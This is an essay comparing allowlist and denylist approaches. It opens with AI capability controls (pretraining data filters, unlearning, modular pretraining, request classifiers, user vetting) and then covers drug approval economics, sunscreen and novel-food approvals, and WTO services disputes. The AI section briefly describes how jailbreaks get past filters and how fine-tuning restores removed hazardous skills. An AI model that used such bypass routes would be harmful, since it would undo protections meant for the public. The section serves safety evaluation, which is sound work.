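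Even with a perfect filter, the skills of attack and defence would overlap, because programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. Deeper cuts to a model's hacking ability would take that help away. Baptista also reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft would therefore put the plainly harmful skill on a denylist and leave the shared one to further judgement.

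### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering because the developer would not have to train a new model. In one common method, RMU, the developer trains the model further so that text on the forbidden subject produces noise inside the model, while the model processes other text as before.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge, and that a small amount of further training can bring it back. Rathi and Radford found that undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much data as undoing their strongest filter. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless encyclopedia text, a related method called circuit breaking quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breaking on its own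 documents could therefore restore a forbidden skill by accident.

A newer approach prepares for the removal during training. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's weights for biology, let text labelled as biology change only those weights, and set them to zero at the end. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, about as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. Training on general knowledge needed about 6% more computing power. The method also works better than filtering when hazardous text is unlabelled, because much of what the model learns from that text still ends up in the reserved weights.

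*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. It describes a model trained with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so that one training run produced versions with different combinations of skills. This is the closest thing to an allowlist of skills, because the developer starts with the core model and adds a module only for a customer who needs it. But the core can still contain hazardous skills that nobody thought to separate, so skills are withheld by default only in the subjects that have modules.

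Existing models are harder to divide up. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into new, removable parts of a trained model. Directing new training on the subject into those parts was not enough. The original parts still held what they had learned before, so the researchers also had to make them forget it.

### Filters on requests and answers

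A filter at the point of use leaves the skill in place and is meant to stop people from using it. It is usually a classifier that checks each request, each answer or both, much as Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent's actions. The developer can correct it in a day and can apply different rules to different customers. It can also catch dangerous material that the user supplies, which a training filter cannot.

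O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also warns that search tools can give a model what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may contribute little then, since a person could have used the same search tool.

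Filters have two main weaknesses. Rathi and Radford point out that jailbreaks, which are requests worded to defeat the safeguards, can get past even the filters on the leading companies' models and are easy to find. A filter also works only while the developer controls the computer that runs it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Some developers also train the model itself to refuse, but NIST reports that when British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Refusal training can work alongside data filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the model whose training data had medical words removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

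### Models with one job

A stricter developer could train a model only on approved material. Any skill outside the model's job would then be unlisted, and the model would lack it by default.

Even an allowlist of documents needs careful checking, because it admits whatever the documents contain. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

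For a well-defined job, a narrow model can be better as well as safer. Rathi and Radford built a model with 224 million parameters to mark the medical words in their training data, and trained it partly on medical papers. It scored 0.894 on a scale that combines missed words with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A general model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812. The smaller model only sorts words, so it could not explain a diagnosis or write an email.

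Most work requires a wider mix of skills. A programmer who repairs a hospital's software may have to understand a nurse's complaint about a drug dose, look up a law on medical records and reply to a supplier in German. A model trained only on code would fail at much of this. The hospital could give routine repairs to a narrow model and everything else to a general one, but it would still be using the general model's broader skills.

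A narrow model can also be dangerous within its subject. Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could misuse specialised biology models to help design pathogens, even though these models cannot hold a conversation. Developers of such models therefore need a denylist inside the allowlist. For example, the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

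Another way to make a narrow product is to put a general model behind a filter that accepts only one kind of request. A bank could have its chatbot answer questions about accounts and refuse everything else. This is cheap, and wrongly blocking a request does little harm if the customer can call the bank. But the model still has all its other skills, and a jailbreak that gets past the filter can reach them.

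### Listing people instead of skills

If the same skill serves both repair and attack, a developer can decide who may use it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training security models, cites two programmes that do this, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both require users to be verified before they can use advanced security functions. Each is an allowlist of users, but default-deny applies only to the advanced functions, and anyone not on the list can still use the ordinary model.

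Biology could work the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous material, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult that database only for trusted users. With the modular approach, the company could give a virology module to approved laboratories and the core model to everyone else.

The admission rules have to rely on things a company can check, such as a person's identity, employer and stated purpose. None of these shows what the person will do next month. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them would misuse the functions. A check that rejects 90% of those 100 and 5% of the honest applicants would stop 90 misusers, admit the other ten, and turn away 4,995 honest people. Under the earlier cost rule, the check is worthwhile if the harm from one case of misuse is more than about 56 times the benefit to one honest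 user. Misuse of a tool that could disable a hospital's computers could easily do that much harm.

Some honest people would be more likely to be turned away than others. A security company can show a registration, a website and a list of clients. A student, or a volunteer who maintains a free software library, may have nothing comparable, and someone in a country where the AI company does not operate may be unable to apply at all. Many neglected systems of the kind Moonshot mentions depend on people like these.

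A user list also becomes less useful as other models gain similar skills. On Moonshot's test, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, higher than the released version of Kimi. Attackers whom one company rejects can download that model, and so can the rejected volunteers. Vetting therefore protects best for frontier skills that no open model has yet, and Maiwald and colleagues expect open models to catch up within months.

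### Evidence that a skill is missing

A low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on their original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing. They had to remove the questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. A model can also fail questions about material it was made to forget and still do related work. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning, therefore recommends using new tasks to test for skills that the removed data would have taught, and then trying to restore those skills.

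Moonshot's comparison with an uncut version of the same model is a good start because it separates the effect of the cuts from everything else that changed since Kimi K3. A second comparison, of how well the two versions repair flaws, would show how much the cuts hurt defenders.

Testers need to try different ways of restoring a skill. Maiwald and colleagues fully restored their largest protein model's predictions of viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped filtered models resist dangerous passages supplied by a user, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

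The speed of relearning can mislead too. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers took an unfiltered model, which had been trained on the forbidden subject, and rescaled some of its weights without changing its answers. It then relearned the subject more slowly than a filtered model, which had not been trained on it. A tester who tried only one method of fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that the unfiltered model was the one that lacked the knowledge.

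The other gap in the evidence is model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, and in the protein models it was also harder to undo as size increased. But their largest models had 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

A convincing trial would compare a filtered model of that size with an unfiltered twin. Independent testers would get the weights, search tools, a budget of perhaps $100,000 and several months to bring the filtered model up to its twin's level on the forbidden tasks. If they failed, and the filtered model still matched its twin on related work such as repairing software or answering medical questions, the developer would have good grounds for saying that the skill was off the list.

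## What approval requirements cost and what they prevent

Economists who want to know what premarket approval costs, and how much harm it prevents, cannot observe the same country without its drug laws, whereas an AI developer can compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Economists may instead use the same country in earlier years, another country, or a similar product under different rules. Much of the disagreement since the 1970s, mostly about medicines, comes from the choice of comparison.

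### What changed after thalidomide

The American drug law of 1938 required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It also left trials on people almost unsupervised. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors still received more than 2.5 million tablets under an exemption for research. About 20,000 patients received the drug, and doctors did not have to tell them it was experimental. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

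Congress already had a drug bill in front of it. *Orphans in the Market* recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced the bill to reduce drug prices and tighten control of the industry. After thalidomide, Congress dropped most of the measures on price competition and passed a version about safety and effectiveness in October 1962. These amendments made four main changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations".
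- It needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people.
- The FDA gained control over advertising claims.
- Automatic approval after sixty days ended.

Applications for approval became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

Thalidomide reached Americans through drug trials, so it is a good argument for the law's new rules on trials. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, which added substantially to the tests they had to run. Thalidomide is a poor argument for that requirement, because it did work as a sedative.

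### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments' drawbacks in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active substance nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman built a model from data for 1948 to 1962. He assumed that companies responded, after a delay, to growth in demand, which he measured using factors such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast the number of new drugs after 1962 and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the amendments.

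Peltzman then estimated what patients had lost, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a drug that costs $4 has a surplus of $6. But patients get no real surplus from a drug that doesn't work, so Peltzman needed to know how often companies had misled doctors before 1962. He reasoned that demand for a useless drug would fall as doctors learned it didn't work. Demand four years after a drug's introduction was much the same as at the start, so he concluded that there had been little waste on such drugs. Seidman gives the resulting annual estimates, in dollars of the time.

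| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Value to consumers per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs, and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition, and so higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |

That makes a net loss of $250–350 million a year, before counting any effect on safety. Peltzman thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He suggested Americans would probably gain by accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster progress. This part of his analysis was highly speculative, because nobody knew how many such disasters would have happened under the old law.

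The test for waste works only if doctors discover within four years that a drug is useless, and Seidman points out that a doctor generally learns little from experience without a large controlled experiment. If doctors never found out, demand would not fall and the test would show no waste. Senator Gaylord Nelson made a related objection at a 1973 Senate hearing, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it.

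### Other explanations for the decline

FDA officials replied that the decline had begun before 1962. It cannot have begun long before, because Peltzman's averages were still rising, from 39 new chemical entities a year in 1951–54 to 42 in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62. He had also allowed for changes in demand. But his method cannot separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed at about the same time. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide itself had made doctors wary of new drugs and companies wary of selling them, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety tests were also becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies had their own reasons to use them.

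The FDA also argued that the country had lost few important drugs, because the number of important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found little support for this. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one earlier ranking by the FDA. Expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

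Older medicines as a whole did much worse. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that the FDA enlisted 180 specialists to help review more than 3,400 drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962. The agency eventually classed about three in ten as ineffective. Both figures can be right, because new chemical entities made up only about one in eight of the new drugs in Peltzman's data for 1951–62. The rest were products such as new combinations of existing drugs, and their number fell even faster, from 298 a year to 94. The amendments may have kept out many useless combinations along with some valuable discoveries, but a count of new chemical entities mostly leaves out the combinations.

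FDA officials later suggested that chemists had used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Commissioner Alexander Schmidt pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. Peltzman could not test this explanation because his model included only demand. The economist Martin Baily had included both the law and the depletion of easy discoveries in an earlier model, and found that both mattered, using data up to 1969. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the estimated effect of depletion almost disappeared.

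### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, could use the same new safety tests, and had at least as much reason to be cautious after thalidomide, which had harmed British children. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The researchers calculated how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per dollar of research spending. The figures below set each country's 1966–70 level at 100.

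| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, discoveries per dollar fell by a factor of 5.94 in the United States and 2.83 in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without the amendments, the effect of the amendments is

5.94 / 2.83 ≈ 2.1.

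On this rough calculation, the amendments doubled the research cost of a new drug. In the study's fuller models, they raised it by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost. British productivity fell faster than American productivity after Britain tightened its law in 1971.

This is better evidence than Peltzman's because it allows for changes that affected both countries. It supports his view that the amendments were expensive, but not his view that they caused the whole decline. The estimate may be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American requirements. Both would have raised British costs and reduced the difference between the countries.

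However, the researchers had only two years of British data from before the amendments. Their measure also counts a breakthrough and a near-copy equally, and it leaves out the patients whom the law protected. Whether doubling the cost of a new drug is worthwhile depends on what the extra tests kept off the market.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States was well behind, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs missing from the United States and generally thought Americans should have had them. He also judged that side effects had done little harm in Britain, and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good.

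In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans had every significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to circular, because the agency counted a drug as "known" to be so only if the evidence met its own standard. A year later an FDA official accepted that some of the drugs Americans lacked offered real gains. The lag also had causes other than the law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one unusually suspicious official had been able to block them.

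Critics of the FDA often mentioned practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States. Some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate propranolol, the American alternative, could take practolol. British doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A researcher comparing the two countries in 1973 would have counted the American delay in approving practolol as harmful, but by 1977 would have concluded that the delay had prevented harm, at least to patients who had another treatment.

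US drug approval no longer lags as it did in the 1970s. The FDA has more reviewers, partly funded by company fees, and by the 2000s it was often approving new medicines before its European counterpart. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 had used at least one special designation or faster route. More than one in ten of the drugs approved since 1992 relied on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result expected to predict a benefit to patients. Faster approval on weaker evidence reduces the harm from waiting but also removes some of the protection, so comparing approval dates alone would show only the improvement.

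### Sunscreen filters

Americans waited much longer than people in some other countries for a new sunscreen ingredient. On 9 June 2026 the FDA (2026) added bemotrizinol, a chemical that absorbs ultraviolet light, to its list of permitted sunscreen ingredients, the first addition since the late 1990s. CBS News' *New sunscreen ingredient wins FDA approval after years of delay* reports that people in Europe, Japan and South Korea had been able to buy sunscreens containing it for years.

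The United States and Europe both use allowlists for ultraviolet filters, but it was harder to get a filter onto the American list. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *News Brief* (2026) explains that American sunscreens go through much more testing because the United States regulates them as non-prescription drugs, while many European countries regulate them as cosmetics. Until 2014 the FDA also had to write a formal regulation to add a filter. A law passed that year let it use a simpler administrative order, but the agency added no filters that way.

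Manufacturers had little incentive to pay for the tests. Once a filter is on the American list, any company can use it within the stated limits without seeking approval for its own product. The company that paid for the tests would therefore share the benefit with its competitors. The CARES Act of 2020 replaced the 2014 process and gave successful applicants 18 months of exclusive sales.

DSM Nutritional Products used the new procedure to ask the FDA to allow bemotrizinol in sunscreens at concentrations up to 6%. The FDA published a proposal on 12 December 2025, took comments until 26 January, and made its final decision less than seven months after the proposal. That period excludes the testing and review that came before the proposal, so it greatly understates the time needed to add a sunscreen filter.

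Bemotrizinol protects against both main types of ultraviolet light, and little of it passes through the skin. Americans already had other sunscreens, so the delay in approving it harmed their health only to the extent that it would have worked better than those products. That harm would include any burns people got because they disliked the available sunscreens and used too little. Skin cancer can take decades to appear, and its frequency depends on climate, skin type and habits, so a simple comparison of American and European cancer rates would not show how much harm the delay caused.

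The European Union's longer list included 4-methylbenzylidene camphor, a UV filter that the FDA never put on its own list. The EU permitted it for years, then banned it in 2024 because of concerns about effects on hormones. Any estimate of the harm to Americans from waiting for bemotrizinol should also account for how they may have benefited from not using 4-methylbenzylidene camphor.

### New foods in the European Union

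Companies have usually waited years for the European Union to approve novel foods. Varacca, Soregaroli and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the EU's novel food regulations on firm investment decisions*, cite two earlier studies that found average waits of 3.3 and 3.8 years. In the study with the 3.3-year average, waits ranged from 0.7 to almost 10 years. Both averages cover only approved foods. Of all the applications that Varacca and colleagues collected, about half had received a decision within four years.

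Of the 326 applications analysed, the European Commission had approved 171 and refused 13, applicants had withdrawn 40, and most of the rest were pending. Outright refusals were rare, but some companies withdraw because they expect one. If all the withdrawals count as failures, about a quarter of the completed applications failed.

The European Union reformed its approval system in 2018 to make it simpler and faster. One authority took over safety assessments from national bodies, and applicants could stop competitors from relying on their new data for five years. Companies submitted 52 applications that year, far more than usual, but approvals did not get faster. After allowing for differences between applicants, the researchers estimated that the approval rate fell by about 20%, although many of the newer applications were still undecided.

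To work out what this means for investment, Varacca and colleagues used a model in which a company can invest now or wait until it knows more. In simplified form, it invests now only if

P × V ≥ h × I,

where P is the chance of approval, V is the value of an approved product, and I is the cost of research and approval, which the company cannot recover. The factor h is greater than 1 because waiting is valuable when the future is uncertain. For example, take a food worth €4 million if approved, with costs of €2 million and h at 1.5. The company needs an expected value of at least €3 million. An 80% chance of approval gives €3.2 million, so it goes ahead. If the chance falls by a fifth, to 64%, the expected value is €2.56 million and it waits.

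On this reasoning, the burst of applications in 2018 shows that companies expected the reform to help, and the disappointing results since then may discourage them. But the researchers observed applications rather than investment, so their data omit products that companies gave up on before applying. Ten of the 52 applications also came under temporary rules for foods already on sale whose status the new law had changed or clarified, so they were not for new products.

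*Relationship between regulations and firm investment decisions*, an earlier version of the study by Varacca, Cortesi and colleagues, offered a different interpretation. It covered 289 applications and found that the longest waits were getting shorter but did not seem to affect investment. Neither version measures illnesses prevented, so the results cannot show whether the wait was worthwhile.

### AI devices for eye disease

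Medical AI is a closer comparison. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion article by two doctors, argues that American patients are missing out on it. The article cites a review in which 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. The doctors disclose links to Harrison.ai, a company that the FDA had refused an easier route for some radiology software.

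The percentages come from *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, May 2025), which covered AI software that analyses eye images and had approval in the European Union, Australia or the United States. Of the 36 products the researchers found, the European Union had approved 35, Australia eight and the United States three. The 97% is therefore a share of products that at least one of these places had approved, not of everything developers had built.

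Thirty-three products were missing from the American market, but many had similar uses. All three American products and most of the European ones detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Another program for the same task helps patients only if it is better, cheaper or easier to get. The gap was clearer for products that measure features on detailed scans of the retina, for instance to monitor macular degeneration. None of the seven European products of this kind had American approval.

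There is little evidence that the extra products helped anyone. Ong and colleagues found no published peer-reviewed evidence for seven of the 36, and only one study for another eight. Of the 131 studies they found, only 11 examined the software while it was affecting patients' care, and only one of those was a randomised trial. That trial found that patients were more likely to attend follow-up appointments, but it tested LumineticsCore, which American doctors could already use.

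The best case for the longer European list comes from Scotland and Portugal. For more than a decade, their national screening programmes have each used a product that lacks American approval. Some of the benefit may have been saved staff time, because people could have read the same photographs.

The three products approved in America had stronger evidence, because all had gone through prospective trials at several centres, whereas several European approvals relied on old records. But American patients had to wait for that evidence. EyeArt, one of the three, was approved in Europe in 2015 and in America in 2020. If it worked as well in 2015 as it did later, some Americans may have lost sight that earlier screening would have saved.

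Approval rules may not explain most of the gap. Ong and colleagues suspect that payment matters too, since a company selling in America has to persuade Medicare, the public insurer, to pay, while Europe has many health systems. They note that the FDA's faster route for promising devices has done little to close the gap. A company may also decide that a small product is not worth launching in America even if approval is easy.

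### One year's delay against one harmful product

At the 1973 hearing, Senator Nelson told Peltzman that his case failed unless he could name a significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman answered that his argument depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. Supporters of approval have the same problem. They can name thalidomide because other countries sold it, but not the dangerous drugs that companies abandoned because they expected them to fail the tests.

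These unseen cases can determine whether an approval requirement saves lives overall. In a simple example, one new medicine would save 100 lives a year, and another would kill 100 patients a month until somebody noticed. If noticing took a year, the harmful medicine would kill 1,200 people. An approval requirement that stopped the harmful medicine but delayed the good one by a year would prevent those 1,200 deaths and allow 100 that the good medicine would have prevented, a net gain of 1,100 lives.

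Approval requirements also delay many harmless products for each harmful one they stop. In an example with nine good medicines for every bad one and reviewers who catch 80% of the bad ones, a year's delay causes 900 deaths and the reviews prevent 960, so the requirement is only just worthwhile.

Now suppose one company abandons a good medicine because of the cost of testing, and that medicine would have been in use for ten years. Delays to the other eight good medicines lead to 800 deaths and the loss of the abandoned one leads to 1,000, so the total rises to 1,800 and the requirement does more harm than good. But if doctors would have taken three years to notice the harmful medicine, the reviews save 2,880 lives and the requirement is worthwhile again.

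| Assumptions | Lives saved by review | Lives lost to delay and abandonment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm noticed after one year, no product abandoned | 960 | 900 | +60 |
| Harm noticed after one year, one product abandoned | 960 | 1,800 | −840 |
| Harm noticed after three years, one product abandoned | 2,880 | 1,800 | +1,080 |

Whether an approval requirement is worthwhile depends on how long the harm it prevents would have gone unnoticed and on whether it made a company give up a good product. Researchers can't observe either one where approval is required, so they have to infer both from places or products with different rules, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they choose.

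### How to measure the effect for AI

Researchers studying AI can choose which countries to compare before the rules take effect. The European Union's conditions on recruitment software are due to apply from 2 December 2027. During 2027, researchers could count how many such tools companies sell in the European Union and in similar countries without the conditions, then repeat the count two years later. They could measure harm at the same time by giving each tool pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

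Imagine that the number of new tools a year falls from 40 to 25 in the European Union and from 40 to 35 elsewhere. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(25 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −10.

The conditions would then have kept ten new tools a year from Europeans, although nobody could say which ones. If the share of tools that mark down older applicants fell from 20% to 8% in the European Union but only from 20% to 15% elsewhere, the conditions would also have reduced that share by seven percentage points. Assessing the conditions would require both results.

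This comparison would have the same problem that Grabowski and colleagues had with British companies, because a company may sell the same improved tool everywhere. Researchers could reduce the problem by looking separately at companies that sell in only one region. Companies also know the date and may change their plans early, so the count should start as soon as possible. Since many companies will assess their own tools, the comparison would measure the effect of conditions on sale, not of approval by officials.

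Utah's AI office, which can already relax state rules for trials, could use a lottery to test the effects of requiring approval. It could pair similar low-risk uses of AI and randomly choose one from each pair to need approval before launch. The other would need only notice to the office and monitoring afterwards. The office would have to announce the assignments before developers started work, since randomising finished applications would miss every product that the approval requirement had already led developers to abandon. It could then compare how many products reached users in each group, how many people they helped, and how many they harmed.

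Such a lottery could measure common harms but not rare disasters. If 20 uses went ahead without approval and none caused a disaster, the true chance of one could still be as high as about 14% per use.

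## How lists treat things that did not exist when they were written

People who write a list cannot examine things that nobody has invented yet, unlike officials who approve products one at a time. Trade negotiators have written both kinds of list for services since the early 1990s, and the internet has since changed how companies supply many of those services. Their treaties and disputes are good evidence of how each kind of list applies to something new.

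### A new service under each kind of list

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO treaty that uses positive lists, a country can make two promises about each sector it lists. Market access mainly rules out quotas, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. National treatment means the country treats foreign suppliers no worse than its own. The country makes each promise separately for four ways of supplying a service: from abroad, to customers who travel abroad, through a local branch, and by sending staff. It writes "None" where it promises to impose no limits and "Unbound" where it promises nothing. According to a WTO paper on investment, countries set the limits within a listed sector by negative list. A country that forgets to write down a limit therefore gives up the right to impose it.

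The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Canada, Mexico and the United States applied from 1994 until 2020, is the model for negative-list agreements. These agreements open every sector that a country does not reserve.

Suppose two countries wrote their lists in 1995, one an allowlist and the other a denylist, and a foreign company now wants to deliver parcels by drone.

| | Positive list | Negative list |
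|---|---|---|
| An old entry covers drone delivery | Open, within the limits in the entry | The country may restrict it |
| No entry covers drone delivery | The country may restrict it | Open |

The default matters only if no entry covers the drones, which depends on how people interpret the existing entries. For example, an entry for "courier services" on the positive list would probably let the drones in, while a reservation for "air transport" on the negative list might keep them out.

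Governments that use negative lists usually protect themselves against surprises. According to the European Commission's *Services and investment in EU trade deals*, a country typically writes two annexes. Annex I lists existing laws that depart from the agreement's general rules, so it would not help against drones, because there was no drone law to list in 1995. Annex II names the sectors in which the country reserves the right to make such laws later. If the country had put all transport in Annex II, it could still restrict the drones.

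Some reservations are much broader. Adlung and Mamdouh report that in agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore, the United States reserved the right, in every sector, to take any market access measure that its WTO commitments allow. The negative lists in these agreements therefore added no market access commitments for services missing from the US positive list at the WTO.

Some countries that use positive lists allow new financial services by default. About 30 WTO members adopted an understanding on financial services that obliges them to let foreign firms established in their territory offer any new financial service. Governments can therefore choose the default for new services whichever type of list they use.

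### Online betting as a recreational service

In its 1994 trade commitments, the United States listed "Other recreational services (except sporting)" and wrote "None" under limits on market access from abroad. Antigua and Barbuda said its remote gambling industry brought in more than a tenth of its national income in 1999. In 2003 it complained to the WTO that American gambling laws shut its companies out of a market the United States had promised to open.

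The United States replied that it had excluded gambling by excluding "sporting" services, since the word can refer to gambling, as in "a sporting man". Alternatively, it argued that gambling belonged in a leftover category, "Other", where it had promised nothing. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, rejected both arguments in *United States* (2005), known to lawyers as *US–Gambling*.

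The judges who first heard the case had consulted 13 dictionary definitions and decided that "sporting" does not ordinarily include gambling. The Appellate Body thought this too mechanical, because the word can be used with or without that meaning. It then looked at other countries' lists, several of which excluded gambling by name. This weakened the American claim to have excluded gambling without naming it. But the entry was still ambiguous, so the Appellate Body turned to the documents that negotiators had used.

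In 1991 officials had circulated a model list of more than 150 kinds of service, most of them matched to codes in a United Nations classification. The entry for "Sporting and other recreational services" matched code 964, which the classification divided into sporting services and other recreational services. It put "Gambling and betting services" in the second group. The United States had copied the model list's structure but left out the codes.

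Several American drafts also included a note saying that the country's commitments matched the model list unless it specified otherwise. The final version omitted the note, for unclear reasons. The Appellate Body decided that other countries could not have taken the omission as a change in what the United States was offering. It concluded that the words "except sporting" excluded sporting services but left gambling within the American commitments.

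The United States also argued that its laws protected public morals. The Appellate Body agreed that the laws were necessary for this purpose, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The dispute continued until December 2007, when arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. By then the United States had announced that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling, which under WTO rules required it to negotiate compensation with the affected countries.

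Gambling already existed as a service in 1994, and the classification named it. The internet made the promise much more important, because a bookmaker in Antigua could now cheaply serve customers across the United States. An official reviewing the entry in 1994 could have known exactly which services it covered and still badly underestimated its effect.

### Music files as sound recordings

The second dispute was more directly about a new technology. When China joined the WTO in 2001, its positive list included "Sound recording distribution services". China later allowed domestic companies to distribute music over the internet but barred companies with foreign investment from doing so. The United States filed a complaint in April 2007, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010). China argued that its entry covered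 only recordings on physical objects such as CDs.

The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in *China* (2009), partly because of where the entry appeared in China's list. A separate part of the list, on distributing goods, already covered almost all physical products, so the entry under audiovisual services would have been unnecessary if it applied only to discs. The neighbouring entry on videos also included entertainment software, which companies can deliver on disc or electronically.

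The treaty's structure supported the wider reading. The treaty distinguishes four ways of supplying a service across borders, but does not separate discs from downloads. A country that lists a service opens its distribution and delivery in every form, unless it writes a limit. China had written other limits, including a rule that foreign companies must work through joint ventures with Chinese partners, but none on the form of delivery.

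China wanted the judges to use dictionaries from the time it joined the WTO. The Appellate Body answered that "sound recording" and "distribution" were general enough that what they covered could change over time. If each entry kept its meaning from the day a country joined, two countries with identical entries could have different obligations because they joined at different times.

China also argued that in doubtful cases judges should choose the reading that demanded least of the country that made the promise. This rule would have extended default-deny to ambiguous entries as well as unlisted items. The Appellate Body found the meaning clear enough without this rule and upheld the ruling against China. In its brief, the Office of the US Trade Representative had supported the wider reading by citing the gambling case, which the United States had lost (USTR 2009).

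In both disputes, a default-deny rule did not keep out services that the country wanted to exclude, because the judges decided that an old entry on its allowlist covered them. Drafting problems are also common in these lists. Adlung and Mamdouh cite research suggesting that close to 20% of countries' GATS commitments do not fully follow the treaty's drafting rules.

### China's negative list for foreign investors

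China once required officials to approve foreign investments case by case. In 2013 it opened a free-trade zone in Shanghai, where foreign companies could generally invest by registering their plans, unless a negative list of 190 items covered the investment. The government later extended the system to the whole country. The Shanghai government's *Negative lists for foreign investment access* (2024) reports that the national list had fallen to 29 items, with no restrictions left in manufacturing. The list still had 29 items in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *稳外资新政发布 教育、金融、医药等成开放重点* (2026).

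That is a fall of about 85%, but the number of items is a rough measure of openness. One item can close an entire industry while another only caps foreign ownership, and officials can merge several narrow items into one broad item without lifting any restrictions.

A foreign company whose business is not on the 29-item list may still need a licence. China has a second negative list, for market access, which applies to both domestic and foreign companies, as Xinhua's *China publishes new version of market access negative list* (2025) explains. The 2025 version has 106 items, down from 117. The Pudong government's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025) describes these as activities that are either prohibited or need government approval. Companies in the approval categories therefore still face case-by-case decisions, even though China now allows foreign investment by default.

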